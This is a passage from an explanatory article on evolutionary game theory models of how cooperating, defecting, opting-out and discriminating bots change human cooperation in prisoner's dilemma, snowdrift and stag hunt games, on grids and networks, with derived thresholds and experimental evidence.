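1/(1 + e^(−β × (other player's earnings − own earnings))).

β is the imitation strength. When β is zero, the person copies another player half the time, regardless of earnings. When β is large, the person almost always copies a player who earns more and almost never copies one who earns less.

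Suppose a very large population plays one-shot games in which cooperating costs a player c and benefits the partner, and defecting costs nothing. There are b always-cooperating bots for every person (b is not the benefit here). Everyone meets the same mix of players and receives the same help on average, so defectors always earn exactly c more than cooperators. A defector therefore copies a cooperator with probability 1/(1 + e^(βc)), and a cooperator copies a defector with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βc)), which is e^(βc) times as high.

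Let x be the share of people who cooperate. Defectors can copy cooperating people or bots, while cooperators can copy only defecting people. Leaving out a factor that is the same for both, the two flows are

into cooperation: (1 − x)(x + b)/(1 + e^(βc))

out of cooperation: x(1 − x)/(1 + e^(−βc)).

They are equal when x + b = x × e^(βc), which gives

x = b/(e^(βc) − 1).

The population settles at this share of cooperators because below it more people start cooperating than stop, and above it more stop than start. If the calculated share is above 1, everyone ends up cooperating.

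| Bots per person | βc = 0.1 | βc = 0.5 | βc = 1 | βc = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95% | 15% | 6% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 77% | 29% | 0.3% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 58% | 0.7% |

With one bot for every ten people, cooperation reaches 95% when βc, which measures how strongly people respond to earnings, is 0.1, but only 6% when βc is 1. At 0.1, people barely respond to earnings. A defector copies a cooperator 47.5% of the time and a cooperator copies a defector 52.5% of the time, so even a few extra examples of cooperation can outweigh defection's small advantage.

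Guo, Shen and colleagues (2024) prove in *Facilitating Cooperation in Human-Agent Hybrid Populations through Autonomous Agents* that if people copy only one another, bots with a fixed chance of cooperating can't prevent universal defection in the prisoner's dilemma, however many bots there are. The bots' generosity has no effect in this model because it helps cooperators and defectors equally. The bots can affect cooperation only if people copy them.

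### Other games, including one where defecting bots help

Bots can change how much people cooperate without being imitated if the best move depends on what others do. In the snowdrift game, for example, a player's best move is the opposite of the partner's. Guo and colleagues use payoffs of 1.2 for defecting against a cooperator, 1 for mutual cooperation, 0.5 for cooperating alone and 0 for mutual defection. Without bots, the population settles with 71% of people cooperating. Adding bots that always defect makes cooperation more profitable, and with 0.4 bots per person, every person cooperates. Bots that always cooperate make defection more profitable, and with 2.5 or more per person, no people cooperate.

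The defecting bots don't leave people better off, though. With up to 0.4 bots per person, the share of the population that cooperates, counting bots, stays at 71%, because people's extra cooperation offsets the bots' defection. Average earnings also stay at about 0.86 per game. A rise in human cooperation is therefore a poor measure of success in this game.

Always-cooperating bots do more good in the Stag Hunt, where a player does best by cooperating if the other player is likely to cooperate. Guo and colleagues use payoffs of 1 for mutual cooperation, 0.6 for defecting against a cooperator, 0 for mutual defection and −0.2 for cooperating alone. Without bots, cooperation dies out if fewer than a third of people cooperate at the start, and everyone earns 0. With at least one cooperating bot for every two people, even a population with very few cooperators moves to full cooperation, where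 everyone earns 1.

These results hold when people copy only one another, and are similar when people also copy bots but respond strongly to earnings. When imitation is weak, cooperating bots are the better choice in all three games, including the snowdrift game.

In *Small Bots, Big Impact* (Sharma, Guo and colleagues, 2023), players of a prisoner's dilemma could also opt out, which gave both partners a small, safe payoff. In a population where anyone could meet anyone, opting out took over if there were no bots. Bots that always cooperated let cooperation spread when imitation was weak, but when imitation was strong, the bots gave defectors someone to exploit and defection took over.

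### When people deal only with their neighbours

Many models place players on a grid, where they interact with and copy only their neighbours. Cooperators can survive there without bots by forming clusters in which they mostly help one another. Bots that always cooperate can break up these clusters. A likely reason is that the bots also help neighbouring defectors, who then earn more, so other players copy them.

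Si, He and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperative bots exhibit nuanced effects on cooperation across strategic frameworks*, found that bots' effect on cooperation depends on what people copy. In one version of the model, each player always cooperated or always defected. In a second, players chose a degree of cooperation, such as 70%, and earned the expected payoff. In a third, players cooperated with some probability, and each payoff came from the move they actually made. The bots were mostly cooperative in all three.

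When imitation was weak, the bots increased cooperation in every version. When it was strong and players were on a grid, the bots suppressed cooperation in the first two versions, even where clusters would have sustained it without them, but increased it in the third. This may be because chance affects earnings in the third version, so players sometimes copy a cooperator who was merely lucky. The two probabilistic versions differ only in how players turn the same number into payoffs, and it would be hard to know in advance which one describes real people better.

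Sharma and colleagues found that bots that always opted out could also help on a grid, where they reduced the number of defectors when imitation was strong. In one set of simulations, defectors died out when bots made up 40% of the population, and cooperators could then spread. At 50%, defectors also died out, but the bots surrounded clusters of cooperators and kept them from growing.

### Bots that recognise their partners

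A bot can set an example by treating everyone alike, but to reward cooperation it has to know who cooperates. In *Discriminatory or Samaritan*, Booker, Miranda and colleagues (2023) compare a "Samaritan" AI that always cooperates with a "Discriminatory" AI that helps only cooperators. They assume that the Discriminatory AI recognises cooperators perfectly, even in a one-shot game. The Samaritan AI produced more cooperation than the Discriminatory AI when imitation was weak, but less when imitation was strong.

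The earlier calculation helps explain why. A Samaritan AI brings about full cooperation when its share of the population is at least 1 − e^(−βc). A discriminating AI raises the payoff of cooperation by helping only cooperators. Cooperators incur the cost c in every game, so they earn more than defectors if the AI's share of the population is greater than the cost divided by the benefit. The table shows the share needed when the benefit is twice the cost.

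| βc | AI that helps everyone | AI that helps only cooperators |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 50% |
| 1 | 63% | 50% |
| 5 | 99% | 50% |

Stronger imitation makes a good example less effective but doesn't weaken a financial incentive. The two kinds of AI need equal shares when βc is about 0.7.

The required share of discriminating AI rises quickly when the AI misjudges people. If it misjudges one person in ten, helping 90% of cooperators and 10% of defectors, its share has to exceed 62.5%. If it misjudges one in four, no share is enough.

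Pires and Santos (2025), in *Artificial Agents Mitigate the Punishment Dilemma of Indirect Reciprocity*, let the bot recognise cooperators by their reputations. In their model, some people help only those they consider good, and each person forms their own opinion of everyone else. If Ann refuses to help Bob because she thinks he is bad, an observer who thinks Bob is good may conclude that Ann is bad. As such disagreements multiply, defectors and cooperators end up with similar reputations, which can undermine cooperation.

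In simulations by Pires and Santos, adding an agent that helped only people it considered good raised cooperation under all four rules they tested for judging others. Under two of the rules, occasional interactions with the agent were enough. An agent that helped everyone reduced cooperation under those same two rules. The simulated people never copied the agent, so it couldn't raise cooperation by setting an example.

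This kind of recognition doesn't require much intelligence. Under the simplest of the four rules, helping makes a person good and refusing makes them bad, so a list of each person's last move would be enough. The agent judges people from its own dealings with them, so it can identify defectors more easily than someone who relies on disputed reputations.

| Model | What the bot does | Needs to recognise its partner? | When it increases people's cooperation |
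|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | Cooperates | No | In the Stag Hunt, or with weak imitation |
| Guo and colleagues | Defects | No | In the snowdrift game, with strong imitation |
| Sharma and colleagues | Cooperates | No | With weak imitation |
| Sharma and colleagues | Opts out | No | On a grid, with strong imitation |
| Si and colleagues | Usually cooperates | No | With weak imitation, and sometimes with strong |
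| Booker and colleagues | Helps everyone | No | Mainly with weak imitation |
| Booker and colleagues | Helps only cooperators | Yes | Mainly with strong imitation |
| Pires and Santos | Helps only people it considers good | Yes | When people disagree about reputations |

### How many bots to deploy

More bots don't always lead to more cooperation. *On the optimal integration of intelligent agents into network systems* (Fu, Chen and Christakis, 2026) models people and bots at random positions in a network where everyone has the same number of neighbours, k. In the basic model, people copy successful human neighbours but never bots. A "neutral" bot gives its neighbours nothing. A bot modelled on tit-for-tat rewards cooperating neighbours and gives defectors nothing, so it has to tell them apart.

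For cooperation to become more common than defection, tit-for-tat bots must make up more than

(k × cost/benefit − 1)/(k − 1)

of the network. With four neighbours and a benefit twice the cost, that is one third. Neutral bots must make up two thirds. With very many neighbours, the threshold for tit-for-tat bots approaches cost divided by benefit, the same as for the discriminating AI above.

Even neutral bots can help, because they reduce the number of human neighbours each person has, which makes it easier for cooperators to hold out against defectors. But too many of them separate people so thoroughly that cooperation can't spread by copying. The best share is therefore intermediate, between 40% and 50% of the network in the main example, where the benefit is 3.5 times the cost. The paper's formula implies that cooperation rises from about 42% without bots to 56% with the best share of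 neutral bots and 78% with the best share of tit-for-tat bots.

These shares are much higher than in the network experiment, which had one bot among 16 people. The formula also assumes that earnings have only a tiny effect on whom people copy, which Fu and colleagues acknowledge may be unrealistic. Placing bots strategically could reduce the number needed. When Guo and colleagues gave ten bots the best-connected positions in a network, human cooperation increased considerably, while ten bots in random positions had little effect.

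### Whether people copy successful players

All of these models assume that people copy those who earn more, and the results depend on how strongly they do so. Fu and colleagues note that people may change their behaviour in other ways, and Booker and colleagues call for large experiments to test their predictions.

The network experiment offers some indirect evidence against weak imitation, in which people copy neighbours with little regard for earnings. Always-cooperating bots do best in theory under this condition. The experiment's bots always cooperated and at the start made up about one in five or six of each person's neighbours, or 0.23 bots per human neighbour. With weak imitation, the formula above suggests that cooperation should have risen towards 100%, but it fell almost as fast as without bots. However, the formula describes a large population in the long run, and the experiment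 had 16 people per group and 30 rounds.

The decline is compatible both with strong imitation of success and with none. Shirado and Christakis found that people were more likely to cooperate when a larger share of their neighbours had cooperated, and less likely when they had more neighbours. People who reciprocate would behave this way whatever their neighbours earned. The analysis didn't include neighbours' earnings, so it can't show whether people copied success or reciprocated cooperation.

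In another group experiment, a bot's example also made little difference. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* reports that average contributions to a shared pool started at 40 to 50 tokens and fell to between 30 and 40 over ten rounds. The decline was similar whether the bot always cooperated, matched others' cooperation or contributed nothing. But participants saw only anonymous information about the group, so they couldn't pick out a successful member to copy. A direct test of such copying would show people what each neighbour did and earned, and vary the earnings independently of the moves.
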